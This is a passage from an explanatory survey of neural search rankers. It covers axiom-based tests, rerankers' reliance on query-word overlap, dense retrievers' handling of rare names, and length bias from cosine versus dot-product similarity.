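Câmara and Hauff concluded that DistilBERT follows none of the axioms and that the axioms, in their current form, may not suit large collections. Their results give more reason to doubt the tests than to doubt DistilBERT.

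On LNC1, query likelihood, DistilBERT and the human labels all scored 0.50. Fang and colleagues had shown that query likelihood always obeys LNC1 with the kind of smoothing used here, so DistilBERT's 0.50 is not evidence about whether it follows the rule. The wording of the axiom may explain these scores. It requires some non-query word to occur once more in one document than in the other, but it doesn't require the remaining words to match. Two long web pages with the same query-word counts will usually meet that condition in both directions. If the dataset includes each pair in both orders, every ranker and the human labels must score 0.50.

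TFC2 has a different problem, because it compares the sizes of score gaps. Suppose a search engine replaces every BM25 score *s* with *e*^*s*. The order of documents stays the same for every query, but for "otter", with its weight of 9.08, the scores for one, two and three occurrences become about 62, 291 and 656. The gain from each extra occurrence now grows from 229 to 364, which breaks TFC2. A neural ranker's scores have no natural scale either, so 0.39 on TFC2 could reflect only the scale of its output, not how it orders documents.

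An axiom can also be a poor guide to relevance. The human labels agreed with TFC1 in 91% of labelled cases, but with the proximity rule TP in only 18%, so a ranker that obeyed TP would usually have put the relevant document lower. This may be partly because the adapted rule looks at the closest pair of any two query words, which in a query such as "what is a flail chest" could be "is" and "a". The label checks for M-TDC and TFC2 are too small to support any conclusion. The 0.82 for M-TDC is nine cases out of eleven, which is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 98%, and the 0.29 for TFC2 is five out of seventeen. The labels are also incomplete.

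TFC1 is the rule with the best support, but DistilBERT's 0.61 on it doesn't show that the model ignores repetition. Two real web pages that differ in their count of a query word such as "otter" also differ in hundreds of other words, and the page with fewer otters may be the one that answers the question. A ranker that used word counts and also recognised answers would therefore break TFC1 often. Only 1.2% of the TFC1 cases included a document marked as relevant, so for the rest nobody knows which order was right. Changing individual words in a single document is a clearer test. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Qiao and colleagues removed words from documents one at a time and measured how a BERT ranker's scores changed. The scores depended on a few words per document, often exact matches with the query.

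The cues also interact, so one axiom can conflict with another. Fang and colleagues noted in 2004 that a long document with more occurrences of a query term may deserve a lower score than a short one with fewer. For the same reason, researchers who later traced a BM25-like computation inside a cross-encoder argue that axioms should be tested together.

### Reconstructing rankings from twenty axioms

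Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021) tested 20 axioms together in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*. For each pair of documents in a ranking, every axiom favors one document, the other, or neither. The researchers trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to predict from these preferences alone which document the ranker had put higher. The forest would reproduce the ranking perfectly if the axioms captured everything the ranker did, and would be right half the time if they captured nothing. On randomly shuffled rankings, its accuracy stayed below 0.52.

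Völske and colleagues tested this on 100 queries from each of two collections. On Robust04, a set of news articles and government documents, the forest reproduced 75% of BM25's pairwise decisions and 67% to 72% of those made by three pre-BERT neural rankers. On MS MARCO documents, it reproduced 64% of BM25's decisions and 61% and 59% of those made by two BERT rankers.

The 64% for BM25 limits what the BERT figures can show. BM25 uses only word counts, rarity and length, all of which the axioms cover, yet the forest still got more than a third of its decisions wrong. Much of this error arises because the axioms' conditions rarely hold. Even after the researchers let document lengths differ by 10%, the length condition of the term-frequency axioms held for only about 7% of Robust04 pairs, and LNC1 applied to only 9%, so the axioms closest to BM25's design gave no prediction for most pairs.

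In a second experiment, Völske and colleagues gave the forest two extra votes, taken from the rankings of classical formulas. Its accuracy rose above 99% on the remaining classical formula but improved only moderately on the neural rankers. The classical formulas therefore agree with one another almost completely, while the neural rankers also do something the formulas do not. The forest was most accurate on pairs of documents that a ranker scored very differently, so the axioms may explain a neural ranker's obvious decisions better than its close ones.

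An axiom can predict a ranker's decisions even if the ranker doesn't use the cue it describes. PL2, another classical formula, counts only exact matches. Yet for document pairs with very different PL2 scores, two of the three axioms most useful for predicting its preferences were versions of STMC1, which concerns related words. Related words and exact matches tend to occur in the same documents. Axioms can also account for mistakes. For the query "piracy", the assessors wanted documents about piracy at sea, but the neural ranker DRMM filled most of its top ten with documents about software and broadcasting piracy. The axioms reproduced 82% of its pairwise decisions on that query, largely through a rule that, for a one-word query, amounts to preferring documents that repeat the word.

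### ABNIRML's three kinds of test

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *ABNIRML*, took a broader approach and dropped the idea that a ranker ought to pass. Their tests describe what a ranker prefers and leave it to the user to decide whether the preference is a good one. They built three kinds of test:

- Measure-and-match tests pair existing passages that differ in one measured property and agree in another, such as more occurrences of the query's words at the same length. The diagnostic datasets are of this kind.
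- Text manipulation tests edit a passage and compare the edited version with the original.
- Dataset transfer tests borrow text pairs that other researchers wrote for other purposes, such as clumsy sentences with corrected versions.

Each pair counts as +1 if the ranker prefers the first text, −1 if it prefers the second, and 0 if the scores differ by less than the median gap between neighbouring results in the ranker's top ten. This threshold keeps tiny differences from counting as violations, as they do in a diagnostic dataset. The result is the average over all pairs. For the first two kinds of test, MacAvaney and colleagues used the 43 TREC queries of 2019, which have about 215 judged passages each. The BERT and T5 rankers in the table are cross-encoders of the monoBERT and MonoT5 types.

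| First text compared with second | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More occurrences of query words, same length | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.52 |
| More occurrences of query words, same relevance grade | +0.88 | +0.41 | +0.40 |
| Higher relevance grade, same counts of query words | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.41 |
| Longer, same counts of query words | −0.14 | −0.09 | +0.13 |
| Words in random order, against the original | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.72 |
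| Non-relevant sentence added at the end, against the original | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Generated queries added at the end, against the original | +0.33 | −0.22 | −0.47 |
| Query text alone, against the original passage | +0.99 | +0.98 | +0.67 |

The first row is TFC1 again, and here the neural rankers clearly follow it, though about half as consistently as BM25. Câmara and Hauff's 0.61 would be +0.22 on this scale if there were no ties. The two tests differ in the model, the length of the texts and the treatment of small gaps, so the change can't be attributed to any one of them. The second row is a more direct test for shortcuts. Among passages that assessors gave the same grade, BERT and T5 still preferred the ones with more of the query's words. But there are only four grades, so two passages with the same grade may still differ in quality.

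The third row compares pairs of passages that contain the same query words equally often. BM25 can't identify the more relevant passage in these pairs, but the neural rankers often can. The first three rows suggest that BERT and T5 still use word overlap, but give it less weight than BM25 does and also use a better cue.

Shuffling the words in a passage leaves its BM25 score unchanged but usually lowers its scores from BERT and T5. The drop was larger for relevant passages, at −0.66 for BERT and −0.85 for T5, which suggests that the rankers use word order to recognise answers. Shuffling also makes text less fluent, and both rankers showed a small preference for corrected sentences from a language test, +0.10 for BERT and +0.12 for T5. Fluency therefore explains some of the effect but probably not most of it.

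MacAvaney and colleagues tested LNC1 by taking a sentence from a passage graded as non-relevant and adding it to the end of another passage. This is a much cleaner test than comparing any pair of web pages, because the rest of the passage stays the same. For relevant passages, BM25 on average preferred the original (−0.18), as the rule requires, while BERT (+0.13) and T5 (+0.27) preferred the version with the added sentence. Length alone probably doesn't explain this, since it had little effect in the matched pairs, and the researchers didn't find the cause. Nothing in BM25's formula produces this behaviour, so the neural rankers can't have inherited it from there.

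Replacing a passage with the query itself leaves full word overlap but no answer. BERT almost always preferred the bare query, even to passages that assessors had graded as relevant (+0.96). T5 preferred it to those passages much less often (+0.27). The test text is artificial, and an exact match may be what the searcher wants when the query names a website. For a question, the preference is wrong and counts as a shortcut. Both models also gave lower scores to passages that ended in several generated queries, so query-like text doesn't always raise their scores.

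MacAvaney and colleagues added ColBERT and a dense retriever, among others, to the 2022 version of ABNIRML. They found that T5 and ColBERT favoured factually correct answers, while other rankers built on the same language models did not. Some preferences also appeared or disappeared because of random variation between training runs. A result for one trained BERT ranker, such as Câmara and Hauff's single DistilBERT, therefore may not hold for BERT rankers in general.

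Researchers disagree about what to do with the axioms. Rennings and colleagues consider them a good basis for diagnosis. Câmara and Hauff want different ones, and Völske and colleagues want both new axioms and looser conditions for the existing ones. According to *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025), Rosset and colleagues found that neural rankers learned faster and generalised better when training penalised them for breaking axioms. This supports using the existing axioms as rough guidance for a model with little data, but it doesn't make them a fair test of a model that already ranks better than the formulas they came from.

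### Axiom tests on current rankers

All of these results concern rankers from 2022 or earlier, and axiomatic testing has shown very little about the rankers of 2025 and 2026. There seems to be no published equivalent of Câmara and Hauff's table for Qwen3-Reranker, Gaggle or GPT-6.1 Sol. Recent work has moved towards other methods. The 2025 reproduction study cites the axioms as background and examines how neural rankers compute term frequency internally.

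The closest thing to an outside test is *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026), which compares three large language models with BM25, a method that marks down repetitive results, and random ordering. Every ranker receives the same fixed set of documents on one topic, so any difference in output must come from the ranking itself. The language models' rankings were not similar to BM25's, which is useful evidence against the hypothesis that these models behave like word matchers. The models also differed from one another in how much repetition they allowed among the top results. But the study compares whole rankings, and a ranker can disagree with BM25 on most lists and still raise a page's score whenever someone adds a query word.

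Prompted language models are also hard to test with axioms. An axiom compares the scores of two documents, but a listwise prompt returns only an order, so TFC2 can't apply. TFC1 can, but the tester would have to rank the two pages twice among the same other candidates, swapping their positions the second time, because the order of candidates in the prompt can change the result.

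## Word overlap between query and document

A ranker can match a query to a document by exact matching, which looks for the query's own words, or by meaning, which also gives credit for different words that refer to the same thing. Exact matching is most useful when something has only one name, such as a person, a bacterium or a machine part, while matching by meaning is most useful when the searcher and the page's author use different words. *Neural Models for Information Retrieval* (2017) reports that the two approaches tend to do well on different queries, and argues that a good neural ranker should include both.

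ABNIRML showed that BERT and T5 rankers favour passages that contain more of the query's words, but it did not measure how often this preference leads them to rank a passage that only repeats those words above one that answers the query.

### Rerankers on queries that BM25 gets wrong

To find such cases, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, compared six rerankers with BM25. Four are purpose-built ranking models: Cohere's commercial reranker, the open BGE model, and a small and a larger reranker from Jina AI. The other two are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with a listwise prompt. The researchers used three datasets:

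- Natural Questions (NQ) supplied 3,759 questions, each with about 16 passages from one Wikipedia page.
- LitQA2 supplied 124 biomedical questions, each with about 145 paragraphs from scientific papers.
- DRUID supplied 875 claims for fact-checking, each with about four passages from the web. A passage is correct if it contains enough information to settle whether the claim is true, and about half of them do.

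The table gives P@1. For the last column, the researchers reworded the DRUID queries.

| Ranker | NQ | LitQA2 | DRUID | DRUID, reworded query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cohere | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| BGE | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Jina turbo | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Jina base | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
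| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Every reranker beat BM25 on NQ, and GPT-4o nearly doubled BM25's score. On DRUID, the rerankers scored between 0.65 and 0.73, compared with 0.66 for BM25 and about 0.5 for picking at random. The GPT-4o models' low scores on LitQA2 are probably due more to its long candidate lists, which they had to rank in a sliding window, than to word overlap.

Hagström and colleagues then graded the rerankers again, using BM25's scores instead of the human labels to decide which passages were relevant. On DRUID, all six matched BM25 more often than they matched the human labels. GPT-4o's top passage was correct for 73% of claims and matched BM25 for 83%. For Cohere, the figures were 68% and 89%. On NQ, GPT-4o's top passage was correct for 85% of questions but matched BM25 for 45%.

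To see where the errors came from, they sorted the queries by a measure of how well BM25 separates right passages from wrong ones:

$$D(q) = \max_{\text{right } p}\ \text{BM25}(q,p) \;-\; \max_{\text{wrong } p}\ \text{BM25}(q,p)$$

*D* is the BM25 score of the highest-scoring passage that answers the query minus the score of the highest-scoring passage that doesn't. If those scores are 7.8 and 9.8 for the query "otter diet", *D* is −2.0. Whenever *D* is negative, BM25 ranks a wrong passage first.

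All three datasets contain many such queries. In NQ, *D* was below −0.5 for 32% of the questions, and BGE's P@1 was 0.31 on those and 0.85 on the rest. In LitQA2, *D* was below −0.5 for 31% of the questions, and P@1 was 0.47 on those and 0.92 on the rest. In DRUID, *D* was below −0.5 for 20% of the claims, and P@1 was 0.24 on those and 0.85 on the rest.

The other rerankers also did badly on those difficult DRUID claims. Cohere was right on 10% of them, Jina turbo on 13%, Jina base on 18%, GPT-4o on 32% and GPT-4o mini on 34%. Each claim has at most five passages, at least one of them correct, so picking at random would succeed at least 20% of the time. Three of the six rerankers, Cohere and the two Jina models, did worse than that. A ranker that couldn't tell the passages apart would do about as well as random picking, so something must have made these three favour the wrong passages.

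This experiment can't separate the effect of shared words, the obvious explanation, from that of shared subject matter. A passage that repeats a claim shares both its words and its subject, so a ranker that matched purely by meaning might also favour it. DRUID is also an unusually hard test because its passages were collected using Cohere's reranker, so every wrong passage had already scored well with a neural ranker.

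The drop in P@1 on the difficult claims is better evidence than the agreement figures. GPT-4o mini was right on 34% of these claims and agreed with BM25 on 75%. BM25's top passage is always wrong on them, so the two figures couldn't add up to more than 100% if agreement meant choosing that passage. BM25 must sometimes have scored two or more of a claim's passages as relevant, which makes agreement easier to reach.

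### What a reworded query changes

Hagström and colleagues gave the reranker only the claim as its query in the standard set-up, then tested a reworded query in which they asked whether the claim was accurate and named the person who made it. With the reworded query, GPT-4o's P@1 on DRUID rose from 0.73 to 0.83 and its agreement with BM25 fell from 83% to 78%, so it matched the correct labels more often than it matched BM25.

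The wording matters because a bare claim does not specify that the user wants evidence. One claim in DRUID is that WikiLeaks published a list of people who hide money in Swiss banks. One of its wrong passages is a message that reads "See attached file: List of Black Money Holders from Wiki". Someone who searched for only the claim might want that message, although it is useless for fact-checking. Some of GPT-4o's apparent reliance on overlap was therefore probably a reasonable response to an unclear task.

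A single sentence from the operator removed a good part of the errors, so the shortcut isn't fixed in a prompted language model. The purpose-built rerankers gained less, between 0.01 for Cohere and 0.07 for Jina base. They learned what counts as relevant from their training data, and the wording of a query has a limited effect on that. Even GPT-4o still chose a wrong passage for 17% of claims.

Adding each page's title to its passages raised Cohere from 0.65 to 0.77 and Jina base from 0.68 to 0.78 on NQ. A passage may answer a question without naming its subject, and the title often supplies the name. On DRUID, where the web pages had poor or missing titles, no reranker gained more than 0.04.

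### Giving every ranker the same documents

*Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, by Arat and Sefer, measures how far language models' rankings of the same documents differ from BM25's. The researchers used 345 sets of eight news articles, with each set covering one story. They took the first sentence of an editor's summary as the query and cut each article to 600 characters.

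Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of document pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings get 1, and unrelated ones get about 0. Agreement with BM25 was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.33 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini, so the models ordered roughly 60%, 67% and 70% of the 28 pairs among eight documents as BM25 did.

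The language models' top three articles also contained 5 to 9 percentage points fewer of the query's content words than BM25's top three, but 6 to 10 points more than a random selection. Their word overlap was about halfway between that of random selection and BM25.

These results are consistent with Hagström and colleagues' findings. All eight articles cover the story in the query, so none is a wrong answer that shares the query's words, and a ranker that relies on overlap has few opportunities to make mistakes. But on DRUID, the wrong passages often resemble the claim.

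Disagreement with BM25 is also weak evidence about which cues a ranker uses. Arat and Sefer ran a second test on 123 TREC queries with 100 passages each. Highly relevant passages filled 74% of GPT-5.4-mini's top three places and 69% of a small cross-encoder's, but the two rankers typically shared only about one of their top three passages. When a query has many good answers, two good rankers can rank different ones highest, and either can differ from BM25 for reasons unrelated to word overlap.

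### Removing the shared words

In *Relevant for the Right Reasons?*, Mao, Plank and Litschko (2025) removed word overlap to test whether it causes errors. They had GPT-5 write short queries, each with one relevant and one irrelevant passage. In 200 of these examples, only the irrelevant passage contained the query's keywords. Whenever Llama 3.1 8B chose the irrelevant passage from a pair, they rewrote that passage without the shared words and showed the model the pair again. If it then chose correctly, the shared words had caused the error.

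The experiment compared the original Llama model with three versions trained further for ranking on MS MARCO. The first version was trained on ordinary English data. For the other two, about half of the words were randomly replaced with translations, either in the queries alone or in both queries and passages. This left each query with fewer words in common with its passages.

| Version of Llama | English ranking (MRR@10) | Wrong choices out of 200 | Corrected once the shared words were gone |
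|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking training | 51.1 | 0 | – |
| English MS MARCO | 72.4 | 62 | 31 |
| Queries partly translated | 70.7 | 20 | 6 |
| Queries and passages partly translated | 70.5 | 11 | 5 |

The untrained model made no errors. Training on English MS MARCO made it a much better ranker on ordinary queries, but it then chose the wrong passage in 31% of the test pairs. Shared words caused half of these errors. This fits the earlier account of how training creates a shortcut. In the English data that Mao and colleagues used for evaluation, relevant passages shared on average 0.9 more words with the query than irrelevant ones. Training on partly translated text, in which words match less often, produced far fewer errors and lowered MRR on English by less than two points.

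The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. GPT-5 wrote all the examples, and the original model's perfect score suggests that they were easy. Half of the English-trained model's errors remained after the shared words were removed, so word overlap doesn't explain all of them. Mao and colleagues suggest that the synthetic passages were also unlike the training data. In 204 other pairs, where only the relevant passage shared words with the query, removing those words changed the English-trained model's choice in five cases. The model could evidently recognise most answers without shared words, but shared words in the wrong passage could still lead it to the wrong choice.

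Language models used in place of human assessors to grade documents for relevance have the same problem. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) took passages that both people and models had graded as irrelevant and began each with an added sentence that contained all of the query's main words but no relevant information. This sentence alone raised the models' grades. When the query itself was inserted, Google's Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen models were fairly robust.

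*LLMs as Assessors* (2026), however, found that among unedited, irrelevant documents ranked in the top 100, a document's BM25 score had little to do with whether a language model wrongly judged it relevant. Both findings can be right, because documents that rank that high may all contain many of the query's words, while inserting a sentence changes the overlap much more. Overlap may therefore explain many of the errors language models make on edited documents but few of those on unedited ones.

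### Rerankers that reason first

Some newer rerankers write out a chain of reasoning before they choose. The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether this helps with misleading word overlap. It could help because a model that works through a passage should be better able to detect that the passage doesn't answer the question.

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, built a test from competition mathematics that separates wording from meaning. For each of 500 problems, a collection of 117,088 problems contains an equivalent problem in different words and near-copies that keep the wording but change the mathematics, in one case only by reversing an inequality sign. When the equivalent problem was heavily disguised, two dense retrievers never ranked it first, though Google's Gemini embeddings placed it in the top ten for 55% of problems and Qwen's for 21%. In at least 95% of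 the failures, the top-ranked problem shared more wording with the query than the equivalent problem did.

Three language models then chose the best match from each top ten. On heavily disguised problems, when the Gemini list contained the right match, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it 44% of the time, GLM-5.2 11% and Claude Haiku 4.5 5%. A random choice among ten would be right 10% of the time. On lightly disguised problems, Haiku was the best of the three and closed 58% of the gap between how often the retriever ranked the right match first and how often it ranked it in the top ten.

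Asking Gemini Flash-Lite to reason before choosing roughly doubled its gains on the lightly disguised problems, to 45% of the gap, but halved them on the heavily disguised ones, to 23%. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described the problem it chose as "a direct restatement" of the query. Rashid and Kellis suggest, but haven't confirmed, that more reasoning lets the model drift towards the most recognisable candidate. The result comes from one small model, which also gained more on problems from famous competitions and so probably remembered some of them.

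Reasoning looks more useful in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), which tested small language models on deciding which person, place or thing a name refers to. It helped most where exact matching could not settle the choice. With a four-billion-parameter model, reasoning beat a pointwise reranker by 8.7 percentage points on names that matched several titles differing only in a qualifier, such as "Mercury (planet)" and "Mercury (element)". The gain was 4.0 points where the name and title shared few words, and at most 1.2 points in the remaining categories. On subjects far from the training data, reasoning corrected three times as many of the reranker's answers as it spoiled, but on familiar material it spoiled slightly more than it corrected.

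The training of these models gives another reason for caution. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes rerankers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a reward. One of them, Rank-R1, earns its reward by naming the document that the dataset labels as best, whether or not its reasoning is sound. If the labelled documents also share more words with the query, as they do in MS MARCO, a model can earn much of the reward by favouring word overlap. No published test of Rank-R1 or its successors seems to isolate the effect of word overlap as Mao and colleagues did for Llama.

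### When a retriever gives exact words too little weight

Dense retrievers often make the opposite mistake. Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *Match Your Words! A Study of Lexical Matching in Neural Information Retrieval*, devised a measure that can show either error. They first worked out how much a query word should matter, from the share of relevant documents that contain it (*p*) and the share of all other documents that do (*r*):

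$$w = \log\frac{p\,(1-r)}{(1-p)\,r}$$

If 90% of the relevant documents for "otter diet" contain "otter" and only 0.1% of the others do, the word's weight is 9.1. Repeating the calculation with a retriever's top 100 results in place of the relevant documents gives the retriever's weight for the word. If only 60% of those results contain "otter", the retriever's weight is 7.3, which is 1.8 too low. A weight above 9.1 would mean that the retriever gave the word too much importance.

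On 97 TREC queries, dense retrievers gave query words slightly too little weight on average, by 0.07 for a model called TAS-B and 0.26 for a simpler one. The errors were larger on the most important words. For "does legionella pneumophila cause pneumonia", the word "legionella" should have a weight of 14.85. Its weight was 15.08 in BM25's results, 13.65 in ColBERT's and only 10.63 in the simpler dense retriever's, so many of that retriever's results were about something else.

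Formal and colleagues found that every neural model they tested gave less weight to query words that were rare in the training data than to equally important words it had seen more often. They studied 42 such words, each of which appeared in fewer than ten of more than 500,000 training queries. On the 37 queries containing one of these words, nDCG@10 was 0.27 lower for the simpler dense retriever and 0.38 lower for ColBERT than on queries with familiar important words. It hardly changed for TAS-B and was 0.1 higher for BM25. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were so few queries.

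On two collections outside MS MARCO, one on Covid-19 research and one on finance, BM25 gave query words 0.83 too much weight on average, while the simpler dense retriever gave them 0.38 too little.

Names can be hard for dense retrievers. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) compared BM25 with DPR, a widely used dense retriever trained on Natural Questions, using plain questions generated from the Wikidata database, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". On Natural Questions, the answer appeared in DPR's top 20 passages 80.1% of the time and in BM25's 64.4% of the time. On the new questions, DPR fell to 49.7% and BM25 reached 72.0%. DPR did well on the most common names and much worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to how common a name was.

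The researchers then fine-tuned DPR on one question type at a time. The names in the training data shared no words with those in the test data. They also tried fine-tuning only the passage encoder or only the question encoder. The table shows top-20 accuracy in percent.

| Retriever | "Where was … born?" | Headquarters | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.3 | 85.0 | 72.6 |
| DPR | 25.4 | 70.0 | 54.1 |
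| DPR, further training | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| DPR, passage encoder only | 72.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| DPR, question encoder only | 45.4 | 72.8 | 73.4 |

After this training, DPR roughly matched BM25 on names it had never seen, so a single vector can represent a rare name. Adjusting the passage encoder was enough. Before the training, DPR's vectors for passages that answer birthplace questions were very similar, which made it hard to find the one about the right person. But the improvement didn't generalize to other questions. Training on birthplaces lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8% and raised the average over the new questions to only 56.2%, still far below BM25. Sciavolino and colleagues conclude that adding training data of this kind can't fix the general problem.

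### Adding word features to dense retrieval

If dense retrievers underuse exact words, adding word-based evidence should improve their rankings. Nardini, Perego and colleagues (2025) tested this on MS MARCO in *Blending Learning to Rank and Dense Representations for Efficient and Effective Cascades*. A dense retriever found 1,000 candidates for each query, and a set of decision trees reordered them. The trees could use 253 hand-made features that describe how the query's words match the passage, and about 2,300 features from the dense retriever, mostly the individual numbers in its vectors. The table shows nDCG@10 for two dense retrievers, STAR and Contriever.

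| Features available to the trees | STAR | Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| No reordering | 0.368 | 0.397 |
| Dense features only | 0.373 | 0.397 |
| Word features and the retriever's own ranking | 0.401 | 0.407 |
| Both | 0.409 | 0.413 |

Of the 20 features that contributed most to the combined STAR model, 13 were word features, six were numbers from the vectors, and one, ranked second, was the cosine similarity between the query and passage vectors. This count probably understates the vectors' contribution, because a decision tree splits on one number at a time and a single number from a vector means little by itself. In the table, which gives a more reliable comparison, word features raised STAR's score by 0.033, whereas more detail from its own vectors raised it by 0.004. The gain was smaller for Contriever, the stronger retriever, and the improvements on the small TREC query sets were not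 statistically significant.

Cross-encoders seem to need BM25 scores less than dense retrievers do. Nardini and colleagues cite a finding by Wang, Zhuang and Zuccon that BERT cross-encoders already capture what BM25 measures, while BERT dense retrievers need BM25 scores added to work well. However, another group improved BERT rerankers by including the BM25 score in the input text, so cross-encoders may not capture everything BM25 measures.

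Exact matching can also work better when it accounts for a word's meaning in its sentence. *COIL* (2021) describes a retriever that, like BM25, gives credit only when the query and document share a word, but scores each match by comparing the two words' vectors in context. The word "bank" in a query about rivers therefore gets little credit for matching "bank" on a page about loans. On two retrieval tasks, COIL beat both classical formulas and the leading dense retrievers of the time, even though it requires exact matches.

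Whether extra weight on words helps depends on where the wrong documents come from. Rashid and Kellis also reordered each top ten with a crude score based on shared words, spelling and length. This made the results worse on the lightly disguised mathematics problems, where someone had planted near-copies. On records of a simulated agent doing household tasks, where the wording varied without any intent to mislead, the same score closed 26% to 36% of the gap between how often the right record was in the top ten and how often it was first.

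## Document length

BM25 corrects for document length through the parameter *b*. Neural rankers have no such parameter and may have learned an unintended preference for short or long texts. Dense retrievers also have a problem called dilution. When the model compresses a long document into one vector, a single relevant sentence may have little influence on that vector.

These effects have different causes and fixes, though people call all of them "length bias." A learned preference for short texts affects every long document, while dilution affects only those where only a small part is relevant.

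An operator can change BM25's correction for document length by changing one number. *BEIR*, the paper that introduced the benchmark (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), ran BM25 with *k*₁ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4 instead of Lucene's defaults. With those values, tripling a document's length from the average lowers the credit for a word that occurs three times from 0.77 to 0.65, a cut of 16%. With Lucene's defaults, the cut is 30%. For a neural ranker, researchers have to infer the effect of length from the documents it returns.

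### Cosine and dot product

Thakur and colleagues compared TAS-B and ANCE, two dense retrievers trained on MS MARCO, and found that TAS-B retrieved much shorter documents. On TREC-COVID, a collection of scientific papers about Covid-19, the median document in TAS-B's top ten was 10 words long, against 160 for ANCE. On Touché-2020, a collection of arguments about controversial questions, the medians were 14 and 89 words. TAS-B also had a lower nDCG@10 on both collections, with 0.481 against 0.654 on TREC-COVID and 0.162 against 0.240 on Touché-2020.

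Missing judgments do not explain the TREC-COVID gap. Assessors had not judged 32% of TAS-B's top ten results there, and the scoring counts unjudged documents as irrelevant. Thakur and colleagues judged the unjudged documents without knowing which system had returned them. Both scores rose, to 0.555 and 0.735, but the gap stayed at about 0.18.

TAS-B and ANCE differ in their underlying language model, their loss and their choice of negatives, so the comparison could not show where the preference came from. Thakur and colleagues therefore trained two DistilBERT retrievers on MS MARCO in exactly the same way except for the similarity function, which turns the two vectors into a score. One model used the dot product. The other used cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the magnitudes (the geometric lengths) of both vectors:

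$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{q}|\,|\mathbf{d}|}$$

On every collection, the cosine model returned shorter documents than the dot-product model. The difference was largest on TREC-COVID, where about 42,000 of the 171,000 records have a title but no abstract. The cosine model tended to return these title-only records, while the dot-product model mostly returned records with abstracts and scored 0.153 higher in nDCG@10.

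A toy example with two-number vectors shows how this can happen. The first number represents how much a text is about the query's subject, and the second how much it is about anything else. The query is (1, 0).

| Document | Vector | Magnitude | Dot product with query | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Title and abstract | (5, 4) | 6.40 | 5 | 0.78 |

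The dot product scores the longer record higher because its vector has a larger magnitude. Cosine compares only direction, so it scores the title higher, since the title covers little besides the query's subject.

The example relies on two assumptions. The first is that longer documents get vectors of larger magnitude, which is Thakur and colleagues' own explanation. A retriever that averages its word-piece vectors, like Gao and colleagues', doesn't produce a larger vector just because a text has more word pieces, so the network would have to learn to make longer texts' vectors larger. The second is that a longer text's vector points further away from the query's because the text covers more. Without this assumption, cosine would favour neither short nor long texts.

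The similarity function is also part of the training loss, so the experiment changed how the models learned as well as how they scored documents. It is still the cleanest evidence on the question, because the two models were trained on the same data and ended up with different length preferences. But the similarity function doesn't fully explain how TAS-B and ANCE differ on length. Thakur and colleagues don't list it among the differences between those two models, so something else in training probably also affects length preference.

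Neither preference is right in general. The dot-product model did worse than the cosine model on most of the other collections. Thakur and colleagues also found that the documents assessors graded highest on Touché-2020 were longer on average, while in some other collections shorter documents had the higher grades. These differences may reflect what searchers need, or how the people who built the collections picked documents to judge. Whatever the reason, a preference for long arguments agrees with the grades on Touché-2020 but could put worse documents first on another collection.

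These are models from 2021, but *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* found a preference for short documents in other dense retrievers too.

### Larger retrievers

If cosine similarity alone determined the length of retrieved documents, all models that use it would return documents of roughly the same length. In *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers*, Ni, Qu and colleagues (2021) tested this with four retrievers of between 110 million and 4.8 billion parameters, all of which used cosine similarity and produced vectors of 768 numbers. They trained the retrievers on two billion question-answer pairs from the web and then on MS MARCO, and measured the median length of the top ten documents for each collection.

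The larger models returned longer documents on six collections, including Touché-2020, where the largest model's documents were about twice as long as the smallest's. On TREC-COVID, the largest model returned much shorter documents than the other three models. The table shows nDCG@10 on these two collections.

| Parameters | Touché-2020 | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 0.205 | 0.539 |
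| 335 million | 0.219 | 0.557 |
| 1.24 billion | 0.230 | 0.584 |
| 4.8 billion | 0.256 | 0.501 |
| BM25, for comparison | 0.367 | 0.656 |

Ranking quality rose as results got longer on Touché-2020 and fell as they got shorter on TREC-COVID. The larger models may have learned to score long documents higher, or they may have become better at recognising good arguments. Either change would produce longer results on Touché-2020, where the best documents are long. Telling the two apart would require comparing long and short documents of equal relevance. Even the largest model was far behind BM25 on Touché-2020.

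### Rerankers that add up attention

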